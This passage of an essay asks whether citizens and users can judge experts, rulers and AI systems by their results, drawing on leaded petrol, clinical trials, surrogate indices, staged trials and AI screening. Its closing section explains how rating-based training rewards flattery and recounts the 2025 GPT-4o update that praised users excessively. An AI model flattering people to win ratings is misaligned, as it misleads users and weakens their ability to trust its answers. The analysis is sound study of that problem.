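With disaster prevention, citizens seem to do better when they choose the policy in advance than when they judge it afterwards, which is nearly the opposite of what the user argument predicts.

Living through a disaster didn't seem to help people judge spending on preparedness, either. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had lived through disasters were not consistently more willing to pay for preparedness than those who had not. Information about how well prevention worked and how much it cost did change respondents' support. Unlike Dewey's wearer, who learns that the shoe pinches by wearing it, the respondents needed someone else's figures to judge a flood dam.

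### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol worked very well for the people who bought it. In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Before the sale began, an official of the US Public Health Service had opposed studying its dangers, arguing that a study might take a year and that ordinary use should show whether there was any risk.

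That official relied on a version of the user argument. Drivers could tell whether their engines knocked, and they were right that the new petrol had cured the problem. But they couldn't feel the small amounts of lead in the exhaust. The people most at risk were young children, who didn't buy petrol but breathed the air beside the road.

Experts did warn about the additive. A fatal refinery accident soon drew attention to it, and according to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, public health scientists insisted that there were alternatives, which General Motors denied. In 1925 the Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it acknowledged that the people it had studied had been exposed only briefly and warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease.

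Longer experience did reveal harm, but only after several decades and through blood tests. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports that American consumption of leaded petrol rose rapidly in the early 1960s and peaked in the 1970s. Sources differ on when it ended. *Ethyl lead gas history* says leaded petrol was off the market by 1986, while Discover's *Past Lead Exposure Shrank IQ Scores for Millions of Americans* gives 1996. Regulators cut the permitted lead to a trace in 1986, and a full ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

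McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or about 824 million points in total. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of 5.9 points. The estimates are based on blood samples taken from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016 and, for earlier years, on the amount of leaded petrol Americans had used. They include lead from paint, pipes and other sources, but petrol was the main source from the 1940s until the late 1980s.

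A loss of 5.9 points matters a good deal across a population, but no parent could have noticed it in her own child. Comparing him with the neighbours' children would not have helped, because they were breathing the same air. McFarland and colleagues estimate that nearly every American child born between 1966 and 1975 had more lead in his blood than the 2015 official threshold for concern.

The ban did work. Only about 1.4 percent of American children born between 2011 and 2015 had lead levels above that threshold. But reversing the policy did not restore the IQ points lost by people who had grown up with leaded petrol.

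### The value of being able to stop

The possibility of an irreversible result should change how a ruler decides, even if the result is unlikely. Suppose a city can't undo a reform that will bring it a gain of 10 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 60 with probability 0.1. On average the reform is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so a ruler who considers only the average will adopt it.

Now suppose that the city can first run a trial, at a loss of 1, which reveals a bad result in time for the city to stop without further loss. In nine cases out of ten the city goes on to gain 10, and in the tenth it loses only the 1 from the trial. The reform is now worth 9 − 1, or 8, on average. But if the trial is too short for the harm to show, the city learns nothing and adopts the reform anyway, so the reform is worth only 3 − 1, or 2, on average.

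Even an unreliable trial can be worthwhile. If it has a probability *p* of revealing the harm, the reform is worth 2 + 6*p*, which is more than 3 if *p* is above one in six.

The chance to stop is worth 6 in this example, because it removes a 0.1 probability of losing 60. Economists call this benefit option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained it in a 1974 paper about whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. People who leave a valley wild this year can still build on it next year, but once they build, the valley is hard to restore. If they expect to learn more about its value in the meantime, comparing the average benefits of the two choices makes building now look better than it is, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

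Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a city spends a year testing a new water filter, people keep drinking the old water, and some may die from it. In the example, the perfect trial is not worth running if its drawbacks, including whatever people suffer while they wait, total more than 6.

Judging rulers by results may discourage them from testing a reform first, even when the test would reduce its benefit only slightly. If the reform turns out well, a ruler who adopted it at once has delivered a benefit of 10, while one who tested it first has delivered only 9. Voters who compare the two will prefer the ruler who took the risk, and nine times out of ten they will see no bad result that might change their minds. Yet a city that adopts seven such reforms without testing them has a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of at least one disaster.

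### When the trial becomes hard to stop

A trial may also have to last so long that the city can no longer easily end it. David Collingridge described this problem as the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

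Leaded petrol fits his description. In 1923 General Motors was choosing an additive. By the 1970s, carmakers had spent decades designing engines around leaded petrol, and getting rid of it meant changing refineries and waiting for people to replace their cars.

Suppose the city in the earlier example can choose among three trials of different lengths, each costing 1, and stops if the harm shows. A longer trial is more likely to reveal the harm, but by then the city will have suffered more damage and going back will be more expensive.

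| Trial | Chance of revealing a bad result | Loss if the city then stops | Average value of the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 0 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 50% | 15 | 4.25 |
| Long | 100% | 50 | 3 |

The medium trial is the best of the three, but it gives the city only about half the value of the perfect trial. The long trial reveals everything but is no better than adopting the reform untested, because by the time it ends the city has lost most of what the trial was meant to save.

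Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct at little expense if they turn out badly, which would reduce the losses in the third column. The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds, because people can sometimes foresee a harm before any results arrive. In the 1920s Alice Hamilton, a physician at Harvard, objected to leaded petrol because she understood lead poisoning, and said there were thousands of better things to put in it. Her warning shows what an expert's reasons can add when users have no results to judge.

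### When citizens can no longer dismiss the ruler

The threat of an audit may deter a ruler from risking an irreversible disaster, even though the audit could not repair the damage. But he has to expect the audit to take place, and citizens may lose the power to hold it as a result of his rule.

After Athens surrendered to Sparta in 404 BCE, the assembly, under pressure from the Spartan commander, gave thirty men the task of drawing up new laws. The Thirty put off the laws, filled the offices with their supporters, disarmed most of the citizens and killed about 1,500 people. Athenians did not need any skill in government to judge these results, but they no longer had a lawful way to act on their judgement. It took an armed revolt to restore the democracy the following year. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, the peace settlement excluded the Thirty from its general amnesty unless they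 submitted to an audit.

The Athenians recovered their power to dismiss rulers, but only through a civil war. Germans lost theirs in 1933, when parliament let Adolf Hitler's government make laws without it and the government then banned every party except the Nazis. It took a world war to remove Hitler. A loss that people can reverse only through war counts as irreversible for most purposes.

Losing the power to replace a ruler is also worse than most other irreversible results, because it limits how citizens can respond to everything that happens afterwards. If a ruler lets the harbour silt up, they can normally replace him with someone who will dredge it. If they can't replace him, the harbour stays blocked for as long as he neglects it, and the same goes for any other problem he neglects. Popper's case for elections, which doesn't require voters to be good judges, still depends on there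 being another election.

Even a small risk of this loss becomes serious if people take it repeatedly. If there is a 1 percent chance each term that the ruler makes himself impossible to remove, the chance of this happening at least once in fifty terms is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. A long record of rulers leaving when voted out is therefore only limited reassurance, especially if a new ruler has means of staying that earlier ones lacked.

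Citizens who judge a ruler by results may not resist in time if he weakens the courts or changes the election rules while wages are rising and the buses are running on time. Someone who votes on wages and buses will vote to keep him, and may be right about both. Voters who notice the changes may still care more about other things. In a 2020 study, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found that only a small fraction of Americans would vote against a candidate they otherwise favoured if he acted undemocratically.

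If the ruler later governs badly, these citizens will recognise it as easily as the guest recognises a bad dinner, but they will have no election or audit at which to say so. To keep the power to elect and audit rulers, they have to object when a ruler starts to weaken it, even if his rule has only benefited them so far.

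## What can people check when they cannot wait for results?

Citizens who want to object before harm occurs can look for early signs of the later result, review how the expert works, make him test his plan on a small scale, or pay another expert to look for mistakes in it. These checks let citizens judge sooner, but they also bring back some of the dependence on experts that the user argument was meant to avoid.

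### Early signs of a later result

A surrogate outcome is an early, measurable result that people use in place of a later one that matters more. Doctors testing a cancer drug may measure whether tumours shrink, because it would take years to learn whether patients live longer.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use records of people whose later results are already known to decide how much each of several early results should count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, among older pupils, each extra point in maths went with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 1-percentage-point higher chance. The index then predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

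For this to be right, the pupils in small and large classes must be alike to begin with, which random assignment ensures. Test scores must also predict graduation in the same way for these pupils as for the older ones, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The most contentious assumption is surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989. It requires that smaller classes affect graduation only through test scores. If they also make children more confident, and confident children stay in school, the index will miss that benefit.

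Researchers who need a surrogate usually can't test surrogacy, because they have not yet seen the later results. Athey and colleagues therefore chose a case in which they already knew those results, a randomised trial from the late 1980s of a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people joined the programme and 1,040 did not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

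Athey and colleagues set this figure aside and tried to predict it from the first months of records on work, earnings and welfare. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early records relate to later employment. They compared the index with a simpler method that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

| Months of data | Predicted effect if the average so far continues | Predicted effect from the surrogate index |
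|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 12 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 18 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 36 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 72 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After eighteen months the index was nearly right, while the simple projection gave almost twice the true effect. The Riverside programme pushed people to take any job they could get, and its advantage shrank over the years, so an official who honestly reported the eighteen-month employment figures would still have misled the public. Companies that test changes to their products sometimes make the same projection, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate".

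Athey and colleagues knew that eighteen months of data was enough only because they could compare the index's prediction with the nine-year result. With three months of data, the prediction would have been badly wrong. The comparability assumption also failed their test, because people in Riverside later worked somewhat less than people elsewhere with the same early records. This may have done little harm, since a difference that is the same for participants and non-participants cancels out. The surrogacy assumption passed at eighteen months, but without it the same data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

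The index has also done fairly well in business. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compares its predictions with two-month results in 200 experiments at Netflix. The two agreed about 95 percent of the time on whether a change had a statistically significant effect, but always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right about 79 percent of the time. Of the changes the index favoured, 79 percent also did well at two months, but the index missed 35 percent of the changes that did well then.

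### The drugs that corrected the heartbeat

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, hoping to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. The researchers first gave patients the drugs openly and kept only the patients whose extra beats went away. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

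Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5 percent). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

Fewer extra beats turned out to be a poor surrogate for better survival. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they also affected survival in some other way, which the researchers could not identify at the time. Random assignment had made the comparison fair, so there is little doubt that the drugs caused the extra deaths.

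Neither patients nor their doctors could easily have noticed this. Non-fatal heart problems were about equally common in the two groups, so patients had no special reason to complain. A doctor who gave the drugs to twenty such patients would have expected one or two deaths in ten months, compared with one or none without the drugs. He would also have had twenty heart tracings that seemed to show the treatment working.

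The Riverside surrogates were safer because they were much closer to the result that mattered. Having a job in the first eighteen months is part of having a job over nine years, whereas an extra heartbeat is only a warning sign of death. Even a similar measure can mislead, though. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how a change to an online service can increase use at first and still drive customers away later. Customers who like a service tend to use it more and stay longer, so heavy use normally predicts loyalty. But if the company uses misleading headlines to get more clicks, the extra clicks don't mean that customers like the service.

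Laypeople can read an employment rate or count heartbeats on a tracing. But to know whether the number predicts what they care about, they need a statistician who can check it against other people's long-term results.

### Judging how the expert works

People can review an expert's methods without waiting for results. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they reach a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turns out.

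Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reported in a 1999 review that most laboratory studies favour process accountability, which means holding people accountable for their methods rather than their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes experiments in which people who expected to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities more accurately, and were less likely to keep putting money into a failing project because they had already spent so much on it. One explanation is that people who will answer only for the result feel more stress and get no guidance on how to achieve it.

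*The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* reports three studies in which people judged cases from several clues. Process accountability improved their judgment on relatively simple tasks, but the advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, where they had to consider the clues in combination.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory resembles a workplace. Most participants did not know which methods their judges would approve of, so they had to think carefully and prepare for any objection. But a civil servant usually knows what his superiors want to see. He can follow the approved procedure without thinking and, if things go wrong, say that he followed it. He may even just pretend to follow it, which Patil and colleagues call cosmetic compliance.

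A longer experiment gave a different result. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their accuracy, for how well they followed a set of guidelines, for both, or for neither. Those who answered only for accuracy forecast better than those who answered only for following the guidelines, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered only for following the guidelines were better at sharing what they knew, and people who read their explanations made better forecasts. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the guidelines-only group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy-only group.

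These forecasters could learn from their mistakes because most of the answers arrived within months. People cannot judge an engineer by how a dam performs in a flood that may not come for a century. For such work, reviewing the methods may be the best check available, even if judging by results would be better.

But reviewing methods brings back the objection that doctors should answer to doctors. A juror can check that a colleague signed an engineer's drawings, but only an engineer can judge whether the drawings are good. Sometimes there are few independent experts to ask. Heldt and Herzog argue in *Limits of transparency* (2021) that institutions such as central banks are hard to hold to account because so much of the relevant expertise is concentrated inside them.

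Expert reviewers who work before the result is known cannot be swayed by it. The anaesthetists who judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent would have avoided that mistake if they had not known about the injury. But a whole profession can be wrong. In 1986 a panel of cardiologists would probably have approved of a colleague who suppressed his patients' extra heartbeats, and might have criticised one who didn't.

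People seem to decide whether to judge others by methods or results partly according to whom they distrust. In a study of American managers described by Patil and colleagues, liberals were more likely to want companies' personnel managers held strictly accountable for how many minority employees advanced, while conservatives were more likely to want public school teachers held strictly accountable for test scores. When participants learned that people they distrusted had manipulated the figures, they asked for even stricter judgment by results, but they blamed the system when people they trusted had done it.

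### Explaining expert work to outsiders

Laymen who can't review experts' methods might ask for explanations they can understand. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2021) that having to give such explanations can make experts worse at their work. He builds on Onora O'Neill, who warned in her 2002 Reith Lectures that experts who have to give public reasons will invent some. Nguyen thinks they may also start to act on the reasons they can explain.

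His argument starts from the claim that many of an expert's real reasons are unavailable to outsiders. A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance, from a baby's colour, movement and eye contact, that it is seriously ill, without being able to set out an argument. If she must justify every decision to people without her training, she will feel pressure to use only reasons they can follow. She may make up a reason for an official form and treat the baby as she thinks best. Under closer supervision, she may limit herself to treatments she can justify publicly. Or she may come to decide by the public criteria herself, and then the baby gets little benefit from her training.

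Nguyen thinks judging experts by their results is less intrusive because it leaves them free to choose their methods. But someone still has to decide which results to count, and outsiders tend to choose ones that are easy to see. He cites an American report that rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by arrests and convictions, which are surrogate outcomes. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have had fewer traffickers to convict, so it would have looked like a failure.

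Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, and he does not want to abolish it. He thinks close supervision is often right for powerful politicians. He also exempts matters in which the public knows best, such as what a patient wants from her treatment. *Glass Hospitals* goes further in medicine, arguing that experts can be trustworthy without a general duty of transparency, though they should not lie.

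Moore (2018) objects to a similar argument against openness by another philosopher, Stephen John, because it reminds him of older medical paternalism. He recalls doctors who justified keeping information from patients by citing a risk of suicide, without evidence for that risk. Experts who decide how much the public can handle may be as wrong about the public as the public is about them.

Another reply is that the damage depends on the kind of openness people demand. Metzen, in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025), distinguishes making information available, explaining it so an audience can understand it, and having to answer that audience's criticism. An engineer who posts his calculations online, where other engineers can check them, has little reason to simplify them, but he has much more if he must satisfy a public meeting. Metzen also reports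 Kristen Intemann's view that the objections show transparency needs limits, but not that experts should give it up. Still, publication alone can do some harm. Nguyen notes that scholars chase public citation scores even where nobody rewards them for it.

Nguyen's argument is also weakest where results come late. The paediatrician can trust her glance because she has seen thousands of babies and soon learned which were ill. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it needs this kind of regular feedback. An official who plans for a flood once in a century gets almost no such feedback. Neither he nor the citizens can check his instinct against results, so less is lost by asking him to spell out his reasons.

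### Starting small

In a staged trial, an expert tries a plan on a few people or in one district and expands it only if nothing goes badly wrong. The earlier example of a city testing a reform showed how useful this can be. For staged trials to work as an institution, people must decide beforehand what to measure, how bad a result would end the trial, and who has the power to stop it.

A rule set in advance for when to stop a trial gives laymen something unusually clear to check. If a city promised to stop after twenty injuries and the trial is still running after twenty-three, any citizen can see that the city broke its promise. Without such a rule, an official who has staked his reputation on the plan can always ask for another six months.

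Experts still have to write the rule, and the statistics are easy to get wrong. Suppose a committee uses a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the committee checks the data five times as they come in and stops at the first alarm, it has about a 14 percent chance of stopping a harmless trial. It therefore must require stronger evidence at each check.

The heart trial shows the benefit of stopping. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, enrolment began in June 1987, and the researchers stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989. They continued comparing the third drug, moricizine, with a placebo because they had assigned only 272 patients to that comparison. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they also changed the rules to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. In August 1991 they stopped moricizine too,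 because of excess deaths. But doctors were already prescribing such drugs when the trial began, so a trial before general use would have protected many more people.

Small trials can easily miss rare harms. If a treatment seriously injures one person in 100, a trial of 300 people has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no injuries at all. If it injures one in 10,000, the chance is about 97 percent. If everyone in a country of 50 million received that treatment, it would injure about 5,000 people.

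Making a trial larger doesn't help detect harms that appear after the trial ends. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, by then in their teens and early twenties. A trial would have had to follow the children as well as the mothers for about two decades to detect this.

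A small trial can miss harms that appear only when everyone adopts the plan. A job programme, for example, may help its participants partly by getting them jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people. A 2013 study by Bruno Crépon and colleagues found signs of this in France, where job-seekers outside a programme did worse when more of their neighbours were in it. A trial can also fail if the person being tested knows when it will end. An official on probation may behave well only until his appointment becomes permanent.

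### Paying someone to find the mistake

Laypeople can also hire a second expert and reward him for finding faults in the first one's work. They then have to judge only the points on which the experts disagree.

Two opposing parties can reduce a large problem to a very small one. Suppose a treasurer's accounts contain 1,024 entries and an accuser says that the total is wrong. The treasurer gives a separate total for each half, and the accuser says which one he disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single entry. A juror who could not audit the accounts can compare that entry with the receipt.

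Arguments about evidence sometimes depend on a similarly simple point. The specialists who doubted that restaurant grades had reduced illness in Los Angeles showed that the original method found the same effect in counties that had not changed their grading. Experts had to devise and run that test, but a reader needs no statistics to see why the result casts doubt on the original finding.

A rival's silence is evidence that an expert's work is sound only if the rival is competent, sees the relevant records and gains more by exposing a fault than by keeping quiet. An employer can test the rival by having someone plant a few known mistakes and counting how many he finds. Fining people for false accusations also helps. In most public prosecutions at Athens, an accuser who won less than a fifth of the votes had to pay 1,000 drachmas, a large sum for most citizens.

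The method fails when the experts can't reduce their disagreement to anything a layman can check. Two epidemiologists may agree on all the data but disagree about which model fits it, and choosing between the models takes expertise the layman lacks. Watson, in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Nguyen cites research in which juries tended to trust the expert who seemed more confident. Interested parties can also hire a rival expert to create doubt. For decades, American tobacco companies paid scientists to make the link between smoking and cancer look less certain than it was.

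In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a layman in this position could look for signs of bias, ask what other experts think, or compare the experts' past records. A layman can't check an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but he can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Comparing records only works if the experts have made predictions whose outcomes are already known, preferably about something similar.

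### Choosing between the substitutes

The table compares the four by how much waiting they save, what they require of experts and how they usually fail.

| Substitute | Delay removed | Expertise required | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate outcome | Often most of it: from nine years to eighteen months in Riverside | High when choosing and testing the surrogate, low when reading it | The treatment improves the early sign but not the later result |
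| Review of method | All of it | High throughout, except for simple procedural checks | Empty compliance, or a mistake that the whole profession shares |
| Staged trial | Little: it limits how many people a harm reaches while others wait | High when designing the trial, low when checking the stopping rule | The harm is too rare or too late, or appears only at full scale |
| Rival expert | All of it, if the fault is already in the plan | High for the rival, low for the layman if the dispute comes down to a checkable point | The layman has to choose between two claims he can't check |

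The substitutes work better together because they fail for different reasons. The heart trial combined two. The extra heartbeats were a misleading surrogate, but the researchers also counted deaths and stopped the trial when too many patients died.

Choosing well is hardest when a plan has no precedent. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term results, so that later officials can use them with more confidence. For the first plan of its kind, the library would contain no surrogates tested on similar plans, and the experts reviewing the plan's methods would have no earlier failures to learn from.

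## Can users judge an AI system by its results?

Many uses of AI are as new as that first plan, and companies replace their AI systems every few months, so users rarely have a long record to consult. For some products this doesn't matter, because people can check the product itself even if they couldn't have made it.

### Answers that are easy to check

Finding two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051 takes some work. But if someone suggests 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer without asking how they found it. Checking the answer takes much less skill than finding it, and Aristotle's argument relies on that difference.

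In July 2026 an AI system produced an answer of this kind to a famous problem in algebra, the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. Each rule has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the rule. The conjecture said that if this quantity is the same non-zero number for every input, a second rule of the same kind will always recover the input from the output. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Fable 5 to find a rule that meets this condition but has no such second rule. He announced it in a casual post on social media.

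Alpöge's rule takes three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and produces three more. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody could tell from that output which input produced it. The third number in the output is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃, which is 0 for the first input and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second. The other two numbers take a little longer to check. A student who knows some calculus can also confirm that the determinant is always −2.

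The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called this "an extremely quick verification". He thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the rule, because more than a thousand terms in the determinant had to cancel. Proof assistants, which are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, confirmed the result almost at once. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a check in Isabelle, and other people published checks in Lean on the day of the announcement.

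So mathematicians knew the answer was right before they understood it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen point out in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI offered no explanation. They explain why certain terms appear in the rule, but not the numbers that multiply those terms. Tao worked out a geometric account of the whole construction but said he still had no fully satisfying reason why one part of it works.

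With a proof assistant, people can also rely on proofs that are far too long for them to read. But someone still has to read the statement of the theorem, because the program doesn't check whether it is the theorem people wanted. An AI system might prove something slightly easier, and only a person who understands the subject would notice. An expert is therefore still needed, but reading the statement is much less work than checking the proof.

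Few products are this easy to check. A program that passes a hundred tests may still fail on the next input, and nobody can confirm a diagnosis by arithmetic.

### Trusting a system that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors may rely on an AI system they can't understand if researchers have properly tested its results. He was answering critics who wanted medical AI to give reasons for its decisions. Many such systems learn from large numbers of past cases, and even the engineers who build them often can't say why one X-ray gets a different label from another.

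London drew on Aristotle, though not on the user argument. Aristotle says in the *Metaphysics* that people with only experience often get better results than people with only theory. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that someone who knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to restore a patient's health than someone who knows that light meat is wholesome but not which meats are light.

London argued that much of medicine is closer to knowing that chicken is healthy than to knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the cancer returning, and they changed their minds only after clinical trials. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because doctors can follow its reasoning, more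 patients will get the wrong diagnosis. London called a blanket preference for such systems "a lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients in some other way.

He did not think accuracy on old records was enough. He wanted regulators to approve each system only for the decision on which researchers had tested it, and he wanted trials that compared it with ordinary care and measured results that matter to patients. In one of his examples, researchers trained a system on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it gave people with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This matched the records, because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, but a doctor who used the same prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed them.

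Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that accurate predictions don't guarantee healthier patients. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, or misread its output. Patients might then do better with a less accurate system that doctors use well. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, describe a Google system that detected a diabetic eye disease with about 90 percent accuracy, roughly as well as people do. Its engineers had trained it on sharp, well-lit photographs. In real clinics many photographs were blurred or off-centre, the system often couldn't read them, and it became a burden to the nurses.

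These are good objections to trusting a laboratory score, but London can accept most of them. A trial in ordinary clinics would have exposed the problem with the photographs and counted the patients whose doctors ignored the system. Decisions about who gets scarce treatment are harder for him. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) argues that procedural fairness requires explanations for these decisions. A patient who loses the last bed in intensive care may want to know why, and the system's success rate with other people doesn't explain it. A later review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, treats fairness as a strong reason against letting opaque systems decide by themselves, but finds the case against them unconvincing where a human makes the final decision.

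London's proposal also relies on a different judge from Aristotle's householder, who judges his own house. Researchers judge the system by what happened to thousands of patients, most of whom could not have said whether it had helped them.

### What a breast-screening trial could show

Researchers in Sweden have run a test much like the one London asked for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly divided 105,934 women attending routine breast screening into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every X-ray, as is normal in Europe. In the other, an AI system sorted the X-rays by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the low-risk X-rays, and two read the high-risk ones.

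The main question was how many women would develop an interval cancer, a cancer that screening did not find but that was diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. These cancers are often more aggressive than those radiologists find at screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the numbers of women and cancers.

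| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found clearly more cancers without increasing false alarms. Its effect on interval cancers is much less certain. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so ecancer's claim that AI reduces them by 12 percent is stronger than the evidence allows. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and they narrowly succeeded.

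The AI group also had 65 more cancers in total, although two large groups formed at random should have started with about the same number. Radiologists will probably find some of the missing cancers in the other group at the next screening. Others may be growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and finding those would only expose women to unnecessary treatment. Finding either kind raises the share of cancers detected at screening, so both look like successes by that measure.

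An individual woman could judge almost none of this, so for her the reading of an X-ray is largely a credence good. If the 12 percent reduction is real, AI spared about one woman in 4,800 an interval cancer, and that woman can't know she was spared.

The answer also took almost five years from the start of the trial. Women joined between April 2021 and December 2022. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 at screening with AI and 5.1 without, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. But the researchers had to wait two more years to count the interval cancers, and they published the result in January 2026. They have not yet shown whether fewer women die when screening uses AI.

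By then a newer version of the software was available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version from the Swedish trial with a newer one on Norwegian X-rays. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45 percent of interval cancers. A hospital that buys the newer version is probably getting a better product, but not the one that was tested in the trial.

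### Why ratings reward flattery

Companies that make chatbots can ask people to rate each answer right away, instead of waiting five years for a verdict. Learning from human feedback means training an AI system to produce what people rate highly. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers use thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a new answer. They then adjust the chatbot, a little at a time, so that its answers score higher.

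The problem is that a woman who asks for a travel plan usually rates it before she travels. Like Plato's guest judging a banquet that is still being cooked, she can only predict how much she will enjoy it. A better plan will raise her rating, but so will a description that makes a poor plan sound appealing, so the engineers' method reinforces both better plans and misleading descriptions.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had. The new version praised people's ideas and agreed with them to an absurd degree. Users posted examples online, and within days the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI first said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account, it later said that it had added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this had probably weakened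 the signal that had limited flattery.

The second account also describes what OpenAI knew before the release. The new version did well on the standard tests, and people who tried it in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released it, and later said that this was the wrong decision. Yet users also exposed the problem. A person who gets one pleasant answer has little reason to complain, but after several days, and with other people's examples to compare, many users could tell that the praise was worthless.

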